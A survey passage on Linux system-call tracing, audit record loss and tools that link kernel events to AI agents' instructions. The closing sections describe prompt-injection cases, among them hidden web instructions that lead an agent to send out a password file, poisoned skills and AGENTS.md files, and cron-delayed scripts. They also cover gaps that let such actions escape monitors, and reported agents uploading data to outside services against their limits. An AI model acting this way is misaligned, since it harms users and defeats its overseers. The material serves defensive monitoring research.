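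lazypoline can also make bugs harder to diagnose. Linux normally leaves the first page of a program's memory unmapped, so a program that follows a null pointer crashes at once. Both zpoline and lazypoline put code on that page. zpoline checks that each jump there came from an instruction it had rewritten, which takes extra memory. lazypoline does not check, so a null-pointer bug can make the program run the monitor's code and fail in a confusing way.

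### How K23 closes these gaps

K23 first runs the program on harmless inputs and records the location of each instruction that makes a system call. There are usually few such instructions, with 7 found in pwd, 10 in ls and 92 in the database redis.

When the program runs for real, K23 begins with ptrace, which catches calls from the first instruction. The ptrace component disables the vDSO and ensures that K23's library loads, even if the program's environment is empty. Once the library is ready, the component passes on what it has recorded and detaches. The library rewrites only the instructions found in the preparatory runs, all at once, and then restores the memory's original permissions. Syscall User Dispatch catches any call from an instruction those runs missed, and K23 handles it without rewriting anything. If the program tries to turn this facility off, K23 stops it. Before the program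 starts another program, K23 attaches ptrace again and repeats the process.

Gómez Moreno and colleagues compared the tools in a stress test of 100 million system calls, and on two web servers and two databases. The ranges cover versions with different safety checks.

| Interposer | Time in the stress test, relative to no interposer | Average performance on servers and databases, relative to no interposer |
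|---|---|---|
| zpoline | 1.13 to 1.16 times | 98.3 to 98.9% |
| lazypoline | 1.38 times | 98.3% |
| K23 | 1.28 to 1.39 times | 97.9 to 98.6% |
| Syscall User Dispatch alone | 15.3 times | 56.7% |

K23 adds about 1.4 to 2.1% overhead on realistic workloads, close to that of the tools it improves on. In these tests, the monitor only passed each call to the kernel, so a tracer that also copied file names and wrote a log would add more overhead.

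K23 also shares its memory with the program it observes. Gómez Moreno and colleagues assume that a separate mechanism, such as the processor's memory protection keys, stops the program from altering K23's data. Without that protection, K23 is unsuitable as the only record of what hostile code does. K23 intercepts only system calls, so it detects when a program sets up an io_uring ring or maps a file, but not what the program then does through the ring or mapping.

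### Coverage by capture point

The table assumes that each tracer is active when the program starts and keeps every record it makes.

| Capture point | io_uring requests | Accesses to a mapped file | Calls through the vDSO | Calls before the program's libraries load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ptrace or eBPF at system-call entry | Only setup and submission calls | Only the mapping calls | None, unless the tracer disables the vDSO | Yes |
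| auditd | Selected operations, such as open and connect, if the rules include them | Only the opening or mapping of the file | None | Yes, if the rules include them |
| LSM hooks | Operations that reach a hook | Only the creation of the mapping and changes to its permissions | None | Operations that reach a hook |
| io_uring tracepoints (uringscope) | All requests, without file names | None | None | Only io_uring requests |
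| Page-fault events | None | Usually the first access to a page | None | Only page faults |
| zpoline and lazypoline | Only setup and submission calls | Only the mapping calls | None | None |
| K23 | Only setup and submission calls | Only the mapping calls | Yes, because it disables the vDSO | Yes, through ptrace |

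## The cost of auditd-style tracing and the records it loses

A tracer can observe a system call correctly and still lose the record before it reaches the disk. The Linux audit system is a useful case to study because many provenance tools take their data from it and several research groups have measured its speed and losses, with very different results.

### From a matching rule to the disk

Auditing takes time even when it produces no records. The kernel checks every system call by every program against its audit rules, so *auditctl(8)* warns that too many rules slow the whole machine. It recommends merging rules that differ only in the system call they name.

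When a rule matches, the kernel collects the details on entry to the call and writes a text record, mostly field names and values, on exit. It queues the record in kernel memory and returns to the program. A kernel thread called kauditd takes records from the queue and sends them to auditd through netlink, a type of socket that carries messages between the kernel and ordinary processes. Then auditd writes them to a log file, normally /var/log/audit/audit.log.

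The kernel has two more queues for records it can't deliver. One holds records that kauditd will try to send again, and the other holds records that arrive while auditd is not running (Faith, *audit.c* in the kernel source).

The first part of this work slows the traced program directly, because the kernel checks the rules and writes the text during the program's own system call. The rest happens in kauditd and auditd, which compete with the program for processor time. Sekar and colleagues cite a finding that kauditd and netlink account for half of the audit system's overhead, so a faster replacement for auditd leaves much of that overhead in place. Slack, the messaging company, wrote such a replacement, called go-audit, which also tidies up the output. According to Slack's *Syscall Auditing at Scale*, one event can take up several lines, and lines from different events can be mixed together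 or out of order.

### When the queue is full

If a program produces records faster than auditd can write them, the queue of waiting records fills up. Grubb notes in *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)* that the queue's default limit is 64 records, which a burst of activity can exceed. When the queue is full, the kernel has to delay the program or drop records.

Linux tries to delay the calling thread before dropping an audit record. In *[RFC PATCH 6/9] audit*, a kernel patch from 2016, the kernel wakes kauditd and puts the thread to sleep. The pause gives the daemon a chance to drain the queue, according to Arch Linux's *AUDIT_SET_BACKLOG_WAIT_TIME(3)*. The kernel drops the record if the thread has used up its permitted waiting time or is running kernel code that must not sleep.

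Administrators can control this behaviour with auditctl and check its effects:

| Setting or counter | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog limit (-b) | The most records that can wait in the queue | 64 |
| Backlog wait time | How long the kernel waits for space in a full queue | 60 seconds |
| Rate limit (-r) | The most records per second | No limit |
| Failure mode (-f) | What the kernel does after a critical error: nothing (0), print a message (1) or halt the machine (2) | 1 |
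| "lost" in the status report (-s) | Records the kernel has discarded | |
| "backlog" in the status report (-s) | Records now waiting for auditd | |

If the wait time is zero, the kernel drops records as soon as the queue is full. The manual says administrators of secure environments will probably want failure mode 2, which stops the machine instead of letting it run with an incomplete log. But a burst of harmless activity can then halt a server.

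When the audit queue fills, programs may sleep for a long time while it drains, so auditing can fall behind even if the "lost" count is zero. A separate counter tracks this delay, and the Linux manual page *audit_reset_backlog_wait_time_actual(3)* describes it as a running total of how long system calls have waited for space in the queue. An administrator needs both counters to tell whether a full queue has caused lost records, delays or both.

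The kernel's "lost" count leaves out some losses. In the version of the code that Faith wrote and others extended, the kernel adds to the count when it runs out of memory or exceeds one of the limits. But if auditd has disconnected and nobody enabled auditing at boot, the kernel tries to print the record in its own log, then discards it without counting it. Steve Grubb (2013) explained on the audit mailing list that the failure mode covers only the kernel, while settings in auditd.conf determine what the daemon does about its own errors. Records that the kernel has already delivered can therefore still be lost if the disk is full. The count also doesn't identify the missing records or the programs that produced them.

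### How far auditd slowed two benchmarks

Sekar and colleagues measured auditd and three other tools before designing eAudit. They had auditd log 80 system calls for every process, including all calls that read or write data. They used two benchmarks, both of which run on a single thread and make a known number of calls. Postmark imitates the file activity of a mail server, and shbm is a script that repeatedly starts the small program echo. The test computer had two processor cores.

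auditd recorded everything, but shbm took about 5 times as long as usual and postmark about 8 times. The other tools let the programs run faster and lost records. At full speed, postmark caused CamFlow to lose about 66% of its events and ProvBPF about 98%. The group then added pauses to the benchmarks to find a speed at which each tool could keep up. Sysdig needed them to run about 3 times slower, and CamFlow 8 to 16 times slower. All these tools had limited capacity, but auditd imposed its limit on the program.

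A three-minute run of postmark produced 26 GB of auditd logs. At an average of 850 bytes per record, that is about 31 million records, or roughly 170,000 records and 144 MB of text per second. If three minutes was the benchmark's normal running time and auditd stretched it to 24 minutes, the rate was about 21,000 records per second.

Few computers work hard enough to produce 26 GB of logs every three minutes all day, but even at a tenth of that rate, auditd would write about 1.2 TB a day on one machine. Slack reported hundreds of gigabytes a day in total from about 5,500 machines, or well under 1 GB each. Much of the overhead depends on which calls the administrator logs and how often programs make them.

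### CPU time and elapsed time

Researchers report overhead mainly as CPU time or elapsed time, and the two figures are not interchangeable. CPU time is the time the processor spends working, added up across all cores. Elapsed time, also called wall-clock time, is how long the user waits.

Suppose a program keeps one core busy for 10 seconds. If the logger uses 10 seconds of CPU time on a second core, the CPU overhead is 100%, yet the program may still finish in about 10 seconds. If the kernel instead makes the program sleep for 30 seconds while the queue drains, the program takes four times as long, but the sleep adds no CPU time.

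Sekar and colleagues report that auditd caused slowdowns of 5 and 8 times in elapsed time, and CPU overheads of 359% for shbm and 654% for postmark. The CPU figures are the CPU time of auditd and kauditd divided by the benchmark's normal CPU time, so they leave out the rule checks and text formatting that the kernel does during the program's own calls, as well as any time the program spends asleep.

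eAudit's average overhead across seven benchmarks and several numbers of cores was also much lower in CPU time (3.1%) than in elapsed time (about 18%). Comparing the 3.1% with auditd's eightfold slowdown would exaggerate eAudit's advantage, though the advantage is large either way.

### Two very different results for auditd

In August 2026, Houssel and colleagues published a comparison of provenance systems in which a tool based on auditd lost almost all records. They ran the systems on separate virtual machines, with workloads that made 50,000 network connections, wrote 50,000 files or started 50,000 processes.

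| Tool | Events lost | Reported CPU overhead |
|---|---|---|
| SPADE, using auditd | 91 to 99% | 13.4% (processes) |
| CamFlow | About 95 to 96% for networks and files, none for processes | 55% (network), 45% (files) |
| eAudit | None | 5.9% (network), 12% (files) |

This result may not contradict the earlier finding that auditd lost nothing, because the two studies measured different things. Sekar and colleagues counted records in auditd's log, while Houssel and colleagues counted events in the graph that SPADE builds from auditd's records. Some of the missing events may have reached auditd and been lost later.

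The settings differed too. Sekar and colleagues tried every option that affected performance and kept the best results, while Houssel and colleagues used each system's defaults. The backlog wait time alone could make a big difference, because it determines whether a full queue slows the program or loses records. The 13.4% overhead measures CPU time, so it doesn't show how long SPADE's workload had to wait.

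SPADE can't be the whole explanation, though. Jiang, Huang and colleagues tested Linux Audit without SPADE in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) and found that it dropped about 99% of events under extreme load. Since auditd can lose anywhere from no events to nearly all of them, a loss figure means little without the workload and settings.

eAudit's good result also needs some context. It writes a plain stream of calls and leaves the work of building a graph until later, whereas SPADE and CamFlow build theirs as part of the process. In the process workload, its output contained 4.1 million connections for a later program to interpret.

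### Overhead by type of eBPF program

Houssel and colleagues also wrote small tracers to compare the ways of attaching an eBPF program. Each tracer recorded only one kind of event per workload (accepting a connection, creating a file or creating a process). The figures below give the increase in CPU time, averaged over ten runs. They show the overhead of the attachment method, and a tracer that logs 80 calls would add more.

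| eBPF program type and location | Records whether the operation was allowed? | Network | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tracing, at system-call entry | No | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
| tracepoint, at system-call entry | No | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| kprobe, at system-call entry | No | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |
| tracing, around the function that calls the LSM hook | Yes | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |
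| kprobe, around the function that calls the LSM hook | Yes | 1.40% | 12.99% | 2.10% |
| LSM program, at the hook | Yes | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |

The order of overhead at system-call entry follows from how each type works. A kprobe interrupts the processor every time it runs. A tracepoint avoids the interrupt but goes through a general dispatcher, which copies the arguments each time. A tracing program avoids both the interrupt and the dispatcher, because the kernel creates a direct jump to the program when it is attached. The LSM program, which has a single attachment, has the lowest overhead of the types that record the verdict.

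Where unwanted events are discarded can matter more than the choice of program type. In a second test, the group ran two identical containers and traced one of them. When they attached an LSM program directly to the traced container's cgroup (the kernel's grouping for its processes), it never ran for the other container and added 0.45% overhead in the process workload. Running the program for both containers and checking which one had caused each event added 0.85%. Recording everything and filtering it afterwards added 1.66%. It is therefore better to filter as early as possible when tracing one untrusted program on a busy machine.

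### eAudit's two levels of buffering

eAudit reduces the cost of each record by moving records in batches. Its eBPF programs first put each record in a small buffer that belongs to one processor core, so the cores don't have to coordinate. When this buffer holds p records, eAudit copies them as a single batch to a larger ring buffer that all the cores share. After every w batches, the kernel wakes eAudit's logging process, which writes out the waiting records immediately.

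Sekar and colleagues use a simple model to choose the batch sizes. N is the number of cores, tq is the time needed to pass a batch through the ring buffer, and ts is the time needed to wake the logging process. The p records in a batch share the cost tq. The w × p records between two wake-ups share the cost ts. The buffering cost per record is therefore:

tq/p + ts/(w·p) = (tq + ts/w)/p

Up to p records can be waiting in each of the N small buffers, and up to w batches in the ring buffer. The most records in memory at one time is:

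N·p + w·p = (N + w)p

Larger batches make each record cheaper but leave more records unsaved. The group gave the two goals equal weight and looked for the value of w that minimises their product. p cancels out, which leaves:

(tq + ts/w)(N + w) = N·tq + ts + w·tq + N·ts/w

Only the last two terms depend on w. One grows as w increases and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. That gives the best value:

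w = √(N·ts/tq)

On the group's 12-core computer, tq was about 0.77 microseconds and ts about 2.85 microseconds, so the best w was about 6.7. On the older computer, which can run four threads at once, both operations took longer, but the best w was still about 6. The product changes little for w between 5 and 10, so eAudit sets w to 8 on all machines.

The model doesn't determine p. In tests on 12 cores, eAudit lost up to 60% of records when it sent each one separately, and none once p reached 18. The group set p to 100 to leave a margin and reduce the overhead further. With w = 8, buffering time falls from about 3.6 microseconds per record to about 11 nanoseconds. Including the time to collect and write the data, the median total in the tests was 48 nanoseconds per call. One benchmark made about 17 million calls a second across the 12 cores, and eAudit recorded them all.

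eAudit also keeps its records small, averaging 17 bytes, by using one byte to identify the event type and storing small numbers in as little space as possible. When the group padded the records with up to 160 extra bytes, to about the size of Sysdig's, eAudit's overhead rose sharply on 12 cores and it began to lose data. A larger ring buffer helped with short bursts, but it still filled up if records kept arriving faster than eAudit could write them.

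### Records that have not yet been saved

With N = 12, p = 100 and w = 8, eAudit holds at most (12 + 8) × 100 = 2,000 records in memory. To measure auditd's backlog, Sekar and colleagues stopped each benchmark at a random moment and counted the records that reached the log afterwards. They found an average of 79,067 for postmark and 87,963 for shbm, about 40 times eAudit's maximum.

The comparison is approximate because the limit was calculated for a 12-core computer, while the measurements came from a smaller one. eAudit's measured averages were below the limit, at 426 records for workloads on one core and 1,007 on 12. However, the limit applies only if the logging process keeps up. If it fell behind, the 16 MB ring buffer could hold nearly a million average-sized records.

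Unsaved records matter most when an intruder takes control of the machine, because the newest records are the most likely to show how the break-in happened. An intruder with full privileges can stop the logger or alter its memory before it saves them. A crash or power failure can also destroy them. A long queue helps auditd handle a burst without losing records or delaying programs, but it also puts more unsaved records at risk.

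eAudit reduces the risk by giving each type of call a weight. A call that starts a program, changes a user's identity or controls another process triggers an immediate transfer to the logging process. Up to eight process creations or file renamings can accumulate before they trigger one, while reads and writes can wait longer. A time limit prevents records from staying in a small buffer indefinitely when the machine is quiet. On average, only three or four of the most critical records were unsaved at any moment in the single-core tests.

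Saving a record on the machine that produced it protects it from a crash but not from an intruder who can change files. Slack therefore sends its records immediately to a separate log server, and stores them on the local disk only if that server is unavailable. It also recommends generating known events on each server and checking that they arrive, which would reveal a server that had stopped reporting. The go-audit tool can also detect messages missing from a stream.

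### When one busy process crowds out the others

Jiang and colleagues point out that Linux Audit, Sysdig and LTTng each use a single collector thread for all processes' records. If one process produces records faster than that thread can handle, the thread may also drop records from processes that produce few. A backup or a large software build could cause this by accident.

The group tested this with a script that ran one process per core, each making write calls at a set rate. On a 32-core computer, Sysdig dropped 98.9% of events and LTTng about 60%. Linux Audit dropped nearly all events once the script reached 1% of its top speed. With the largest buffers the machine could support, Linux Audit still dropped about 99% of events, Sysdig 88% and LTTng 52%.

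A more realistic test ran two web applications on one server. The group kept the first busy with 20 simulated visitors and looked for any record of a test connection in the second. Linux Audit and Sysdig had no record of the connection in any of the 120 trials, and LTTng had no record of it in 107. Giving each application a separate processor quota made almost no difference, because the busy application stayed within its quota and the shared collector still fell behind.

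A collector can avoid dropping records by using more processor time, but this slowed other applications by up to 59.1% on average in the group's tests. The trade-off between delay and loss applies to the whole machine, so one program's activity can slow another program or cause its records to be lost.

NoDrop, the group's own system, gives every thread a separate buffer. When the buffer is full, the kernel pauses the thread and runs the logging code inside it, using that thread's share of the processor. A busy program therefore slows itself down and can't displace other programs' records. NoDrop lost no events in any of the tests. It slowed three popular applications by 4.0% on average, however busy the script was.

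Across the applications tested, processing took 6.58% longer on average with NoDrop than with no auditing, and 6.30% less time than with Sysdig. NoDrop was slower than Sysdig in some cases where the machine had idle cores, because Sysdig could use them and NoDrop could not. On a 32-core virtual machine, NoDrop slowed postmark by 19.1%, compared with 8.6% for Sysdig.

NoDrop's logging code shares an address space with the program it monitors, so it needs protection from that program. It runs at a random address, has its own working memory and uses processor protection keys, which K23 also uses. The logging code runs only when a buffer fills or a thread exits, so the records of a quiet, long-running thread could remain unsaved for a long time.

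### Signing records as the kernel makes them

Newer systems accept that an intruder may reach unsaved records, so they try to make any changes detectable. They calculate a short tag from each record and a secret key. After each record, the kernel replaces the key and erases the old one, so someone who takes over the machine later cannot produce valid tags for earlier records. An auditor who knows the original key can recalculate the tags and compare them with the recorded ones.

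*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes weaknesses in two earlier designs. KennyLoggings stores a readable tag with every record, so an intruder could remove the end of the log and present an older tag that matches the rest. QuickLog2 keeps one combined tag for the whole log, so an auditor can tell that something has changed but not where. The paper's system, Nitro, also combines tags but occasionally saves an encrypted copy, so the auditor can find the last point where the log was intact. Nitro runs as eBPF programs and signs records separately on each core.

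The group measured losses with the seven eAudit benchmarks, running 16 threads on a virtual machine with 36 logical cores:

| System | Records lost, depending on the benchmark |
|---|---|
| QuickLog2, built on auditd | 31 to 98% |
| eAudit with signing added | 10 to 52% |
| eAudit | 0 to 4.9% |
| Nitro | 0 to 2.2% |

eAudit lost some records here, although the finished version had lost none in its developers' own tests or in the August 2026 comparison. Sekar and colleagues had tested it on up to 12 cores and warned that larger machines might need further changes to the design. The results for eAudit with signing show that adding even a fast signature to an existing tracer can overload it.

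A tag can reveal that a record is missing but can't restore it. Nitro also moves records to storage less often than eAudit, which saves processor time but leaves more records in memory for an intruder to destroy. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining signatures with storage that nobody can rewrite. As they define the scheme, losing a signed record to overload would make the tags disagree, just as a deliberate deletion would.

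## Linking kernel events to the AI agent that caused them

An AI agent's own log, or trajectory, lists the messages it exchanged with the model and the tools it used, while the kernel's log lists processes, files and connections. Neither log links instructions to the events they produced, so an investigator who sees in the kernel's log that a file was overwritten can't look up the message that led to it.

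### What each log leaves out

The smallest entry in a trajectory is a single action, even if that action runs a program that does many things. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent looking for fabricated entries in a bibliography. The agent ran a short piece of code that looked up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The trajectory has one entry for this code, while the system-call record shows 35 connections. In another example, a script uploads the user's private keys and then does the work the agent expected. The trajectory shows only one command that finished successfully.

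A monitor that checks only tool calls has the same weakness. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of enforcing rules such as "run the tests before committing". Three tools that looked only at tool calls did about as well as the paper's own kernel-level tool when the agent broke a rule directly, but they caught almost nothing when the forbidden action was inside a harmless-looking file.

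Some of the agent's history may also be in another file. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, found that jobs the agent schedules can run in separate sessions, so their actions don't appear in the main transcript. When OpenClaw delegates work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the request as coming from a user, so an investigator could easily blame a person for an instruction that another agent wrote.

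The kernel's log shows that a process connected to a server, but not which model reply led to the connection. A subagent may even share a process with its parent, so the process doesn't always identify the agent. Wong and Chen (2026) argue in *ExecWeave* that a wrong link can do more damage than an entry marked "unknown", because one agent may be blamed for what another did.

### AgentSight's three clues

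AgentSight, published in August 2025, observes both sides from outside the agent. It works in four steps.

1. It attaches eBPF programs to the library that encrypts the agent's network traffic. They copy messages to the model before encryption and replies after decryption.
2. Other eBPF programs record new processes, file openings and network connections. They keep track of the agent's descendants and discard events from all other processes.
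3. A user-space program links each reply to later events using three clues. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event's arguments.
4. A second language model reads the linked events and judges whether they fit the agent's task.

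*AgentSight* describes three case studies. In the first, a user asked an agent to build a C project whose README file led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's password file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. In another, an agent repeated a web search with the same incorrect arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the last, six coding agents worked together, and the developers could see from 3,153 merged events that some agents were waiting for files that others had locked.

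AgentSight's developers measured its overhead on three tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Monitoring added 3.4% to the time needed to study a code repository, 4.9% to the time needed to write code and 0.4% to the time needed to compile a project, an average of 2.9%.

The links were good enough to explain what happened in these runs, but the developers didn't count how many were correct. Each clue can fail. Ancestry connects an event to the agent but not to a particular reply. Timing becomes ambiguous if the agent runs several commands at once or if one command runs for ten minutes. Text can change between the model and the program. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), a study of 47,828 shell calls, found that Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. An exact text comparison could miss some of the altered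 calls.

Wong and Chen's ExecWeave handles uncertain matches more cautiously. It searches for processes that fit a command the agent requested, normally for no more than three seconds, and creates a link only if it finds exactly one. In tests with artificial event logs, this rule correctly produced no link when several processes fitted, while a version that always chose the nearest process made false links. But when the researchers removed the true process from the log and left one similar process, ExecWeave could link the command to that process instead.

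Missing records can therefore create false links as well as gaps. ExecWeave's portable collector takes periodic snapshots, so it often misses short processes. When it took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, it detected 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds, but it detected none when it took one every 500 milliseconds.

### Agent-Warden's marker

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, don't match events after the fact. Their system puts a marker on the agent's first process and passes it on by four rules:

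- A new process inherits its parent's marker and keeps it when it starts another program.
- When a marked process writes to a regular file, the file becomes marked.
- When an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process becomes marked.
- When a marked process exits, its parent becomes marked.

Agent-Warden applies the rules for reading and writing only after the operation succeeds, so a refused read doesn't spread the marker. One version of the system stores a file's marker with the kernel's inode, and the marker survives a rename.

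In the test, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script later read the renamed file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent application reports about itself, had no record of what the monitoring script did. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of its two storage methods and two kinds of processor.

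However, Cui and colleagues had designed the chain in advance and based the expected result on the same four rules. The 120 successes therefore show that the software applies its rules reliably, but not how often those rules give the right answer in ordinary agent work. The researchers also did not report how many unrelated processes the software marked.

Agent-Warden added 0.2 to 3.5% to elapsed time, depending on the processor and storage method. These figures come from an artificial workload that repeated a sequence of process and file operations 1,000 times, so they aren't directly comparable with AgentSight's. Agent-Warden misses io_uring requests and memory-mapped access. Because it doesn't read model traffic, it can connect an event to the agent but not to a particular instruction.

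### AgentLoupe's numbered labels

AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues presented in autumn 2026, combines the two approaches. Like AgentSight, it reads model traffic at the encryption library. When it recognises a new prompt, the kernel assigns the interaction a number and labels the sending thread with that number. Child processes inherit the label. If a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the label with the file's inode, and a process that later opens or executes the file receives the label. Labels can also pass through sockets.

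Every record includes one of these numbers, so an analyst can collect the effects of one interaction without guessing from times or matching text. AgentLoupe still has to recognise the prompt, which it does by looking for keywords that OpenAI and Anthropic put near the start of messages. An administrator also has to attach it to the encryption code that each agent uses.

Without restrictions, a long session would collect labels from everything it read. AgentLoupe therefore gives each independent prompt a new number and records its connection to the previous one. It also prevents an older label from replacing a newer one. It blocks labels from other sessions but records the attempted transfer.

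Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two cases. One was the attack described earlier, in which an agent schedules a script and cron runs it, possibly after the agent has exited. AgentLoupe followed the label from the user's request to the script, then to the process that cron started and the network connection that process made. In the other case, one session wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance on a project. A later session, given an ordinary request, read the file and ran the command in it. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the file.

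According to Bao and colleagues, AgentSight would miss both connections. That conclusion rests on AgentSight's design, since they did not report running it on either case. They did compare the overhead of both tools on the same computer:

| Claude Code task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, without passing labels on | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
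| Compiling a project | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The compilation figures suggest that most of AgentLoupe's overhead comes from passing labels on. But each figure is an average of only five runs, and agents' run times vary. When Bühler and colleagues repeated agent tasks ten times, the standard deviation was between 7% and 85% of the median time. Differences of a few percentage points on the first two tasks could easily be due to chance.

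AgentLoupe's error rates are also unknown. Bao and colleagues did not measure how often it misses a connection or makes a false one.

### A file executed an hour later

Suppose a system service runs a shell script called tidy.sh every night. A user asks an agent to update the script, and the agent introduces a mistake. An hour later, after the agent has exited, the service starts a shell to run the script, which overwrites the mail server's settings. Nobody has run all three systems on a case like this, but their designs suggest what each would report.

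| System | When the agent edits the script | When the script overwrites the settings |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Links the edit to a model reply | Reports nothing, because the shell does not descend from the agent |
| Agent-Warden | Marks the file | Connects the overwrite to the agent, but not to an instruction |
| AgentLoupe | Labels the file with the interaction's number | Connects the overwrite to that interaction |

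An investigator with AgentSight's record and a separate log of the whole machine could still make the connection by hand. The record shows that the agent edited tidy.sh, and the log shows the service running it. This works if the investigator thinks to search for the script's name and nobody has renamed the script.

Agent-Warden might lose its marker during the hour. The version that stores markers with inodes keeps them only in memory, so a marker disappears if the kernel discards the inode to free memory or the machine restarts. In the group's test, the delayed read came tens of seconds after the agent finished its main work, a much easier case than an hour on a busy server.

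Agent-Warden could miss the connection if the agent had replaced a compiled program instead of a script. A shell has to read a script to run it, and Agent-Warden's third rule then passes on the marker. But the kernel loads a compiled program by mapping it into memory, and none of the four rules passes a marker from a file to the process that executes it. AgentLoupe has a separate rule for execution.

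AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory, so a restart would presumably erase them. Each file seems to hold only one label at a time, with newer labels replacing older ones. Suppose that after the faulty edit, the user asks the agent to correct a spelling mistake in a comment. The label would then link the overwritten settings to the spelling request. AgentLoupe's log still contains the earlier edit, but an analyst would have to look beyond the label to find it.

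A monitor that looks for harmful actions one at a time can also miss an attack whose harm is delayed. In four of Bühler and colleagues' security tests, an agent ran a script that added a malicious address to a code repository's settings. AgentSpy raised no alert in any of them, because the agent was allowed to change that file and the change would do no harm until someone sent code to the address. If the settings file had carried a label, an investigator who noticed a later upload could have traced it back to the script.

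### Missed links and over-marking

A link is missed when the agent caused an event but the record doesn't connect the two. Over-marking occurs when an event carries the agent's marker but the agent didn't cause it. Looser rules for passing on markers reduce missed links but increase over-marking.

Over-marking can grow quickly through the dependence explosion described earlier. The survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) notes that m inputs and n outputs allow up to m × n possible flows. A program that reads 20 files and then writes 30 has up to 600 possible flows. If an agent wrote one of the 20 input files, all 30 outputs become marked. The problem long predates AI agents. Lee, Zhang and Xu found in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* that it made investigating attacks through long-running programs almost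 infeasible.

Agent-Warden's exit rule makes over-marking more likely. When the shell that ran tidy.sh exits, the service that started it becomes marked, and every job the service starts afterwards inherits the marker. Cui and colleagues accept some false links to avoid losing track of short-lived processes. They also point out that if a process's original parent has exited, the rule may mark systemd, which starts most services on many Linux machines. Everything systemd started from then on would also inherit the marker.

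AgentLoupe has no exit rule, but it could have a similar problem with cron. Cron has to open the schedule that the agent wrote, and under the rules Bao and colleagues describe, it would then take the label and pass it to its other jobs. Users can reduce this problem by making labels expire or by excluding certain sources. But a label that expired after 30 minutes would be gone by the time tidy.sh ran.

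Over-marking is sometimes deliberate. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which marks any process that has read sensitive data such as a password file. A command's output returns to the agent through a pipe, so after one such read, the agent and every command it later starts are marked for the rest of the session. Most of those commands may never touch the secret, but the model could have copied it into any of them, and the kernel cannot check.

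This caution creates extra work in Argus. An unmarked process can download from an approved package registry without further checks, but once the process is marked, a language model must review the same download unless the user's request covered that destination.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that labels also accumulate in ActPlane and can leave files and processes too restricted. Their remedy is to start a fresh subprocess without the inherited labels. This works if the new process begins unrelated work, but if it continues the old work, dropping the labels could cause the monitor to miss the connection.

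These labels also don't follow a file to another machine. If the agent saves tidy.sh to a shared code repository and a second server downloads it, the second server's kernel has no label for the file.

Bao and colleagues call for experiments in which the true connections are known beforehand, so researchers can count both missed and false connections. Such an experiment would need plenty of unrelated activity on the same machine. In Agent-Warden's test, a tool that marked every process and file would have marked everything in the expected chain.

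## Which weaknesses matter when an AI agent wrote the code

An AI agent writes new code for almost every task, and often nobody reads it before it runs. Some weaknesses in a tracer distort the record even when the code is innocent, while others rarely do so unless someone intends it. How far to trust a trace therefore depends on what the agent ran and why.

### Three cases

A mistaken agent follows its instructions but gets something wrong, like the agent that introduced a fault into tidy.sh.

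A redirected agent acts on hostile text it has read, such as hidden instructions on a web page. The attacker who wrote the text can also supply a finished program, so the attack doesn't depend on what the model can write. Bühler and colleagues tested five attacks of this kind using skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular type of task. Each skill contained an instruction to run a malicious script, and the agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs.

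An agent with its own aim works towards a result its operators did not set, such as a passing score obtained by cheating. "Aim" here describes a pattern in the agent's actions and doesn't imply that it has wishes.

Real incidents don't always fit one case. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing examples of its agents breaking rules, and Bühler and colleagues describe two of them. In one, an agent already had the correct data on its machine but uploaded it to a public website without permission, because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. In the other, a group of agents was told to use only local files. A fault stopped them from reading one another's files, so they exchanged a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. In both incidents the agents were doing their assigned task but broke a limit on how to do it. A system-call trace would show the connection to the outside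 service, but the entry would look the same whether the agent had misunderstood the rule, ignored it or obeyed a hostile instruction.

The table compares the weaknesses across the three cases. A dagger (†) means that no study has measured the weakness in agents, so the entry is inferred from how the weakness works.

| Weakness | Mistaken agent | Redirected agent | Agent with its own aim | Sign in the record |
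|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument races | Rare, because they need a bug in a program that shares memory† | Need intent and skill, but the attacker can supply the code† | Need intent and skill, which strong models may have† | Usually none, because the false entry looks normal |
| Races over files and shared state | Occasional, when parallel jobs move files or reuse descriptors† | Can happen by accident, and an attacker can supply code that causes them† | Can happen by accident, and causing them on purpose takes skill† | Sometimes, if the trace includes the rename or the reused descriptor |
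| Indirect effects | Common, because ordinary work involves redirection, interpreters and background services | Common and need no skill, as in the test where cron ran an agent's script later | Common, whether or not the agent would benefit from hiding anything† | Usually, but someone has to connect the events |
| Activity with no matching call | Common for mapped files, less so for io_uring† | Happens whenever the attacker's program uses these features† | Happens by accident, and deliberate use takes some skill† | The set-up calls, but not each later access |
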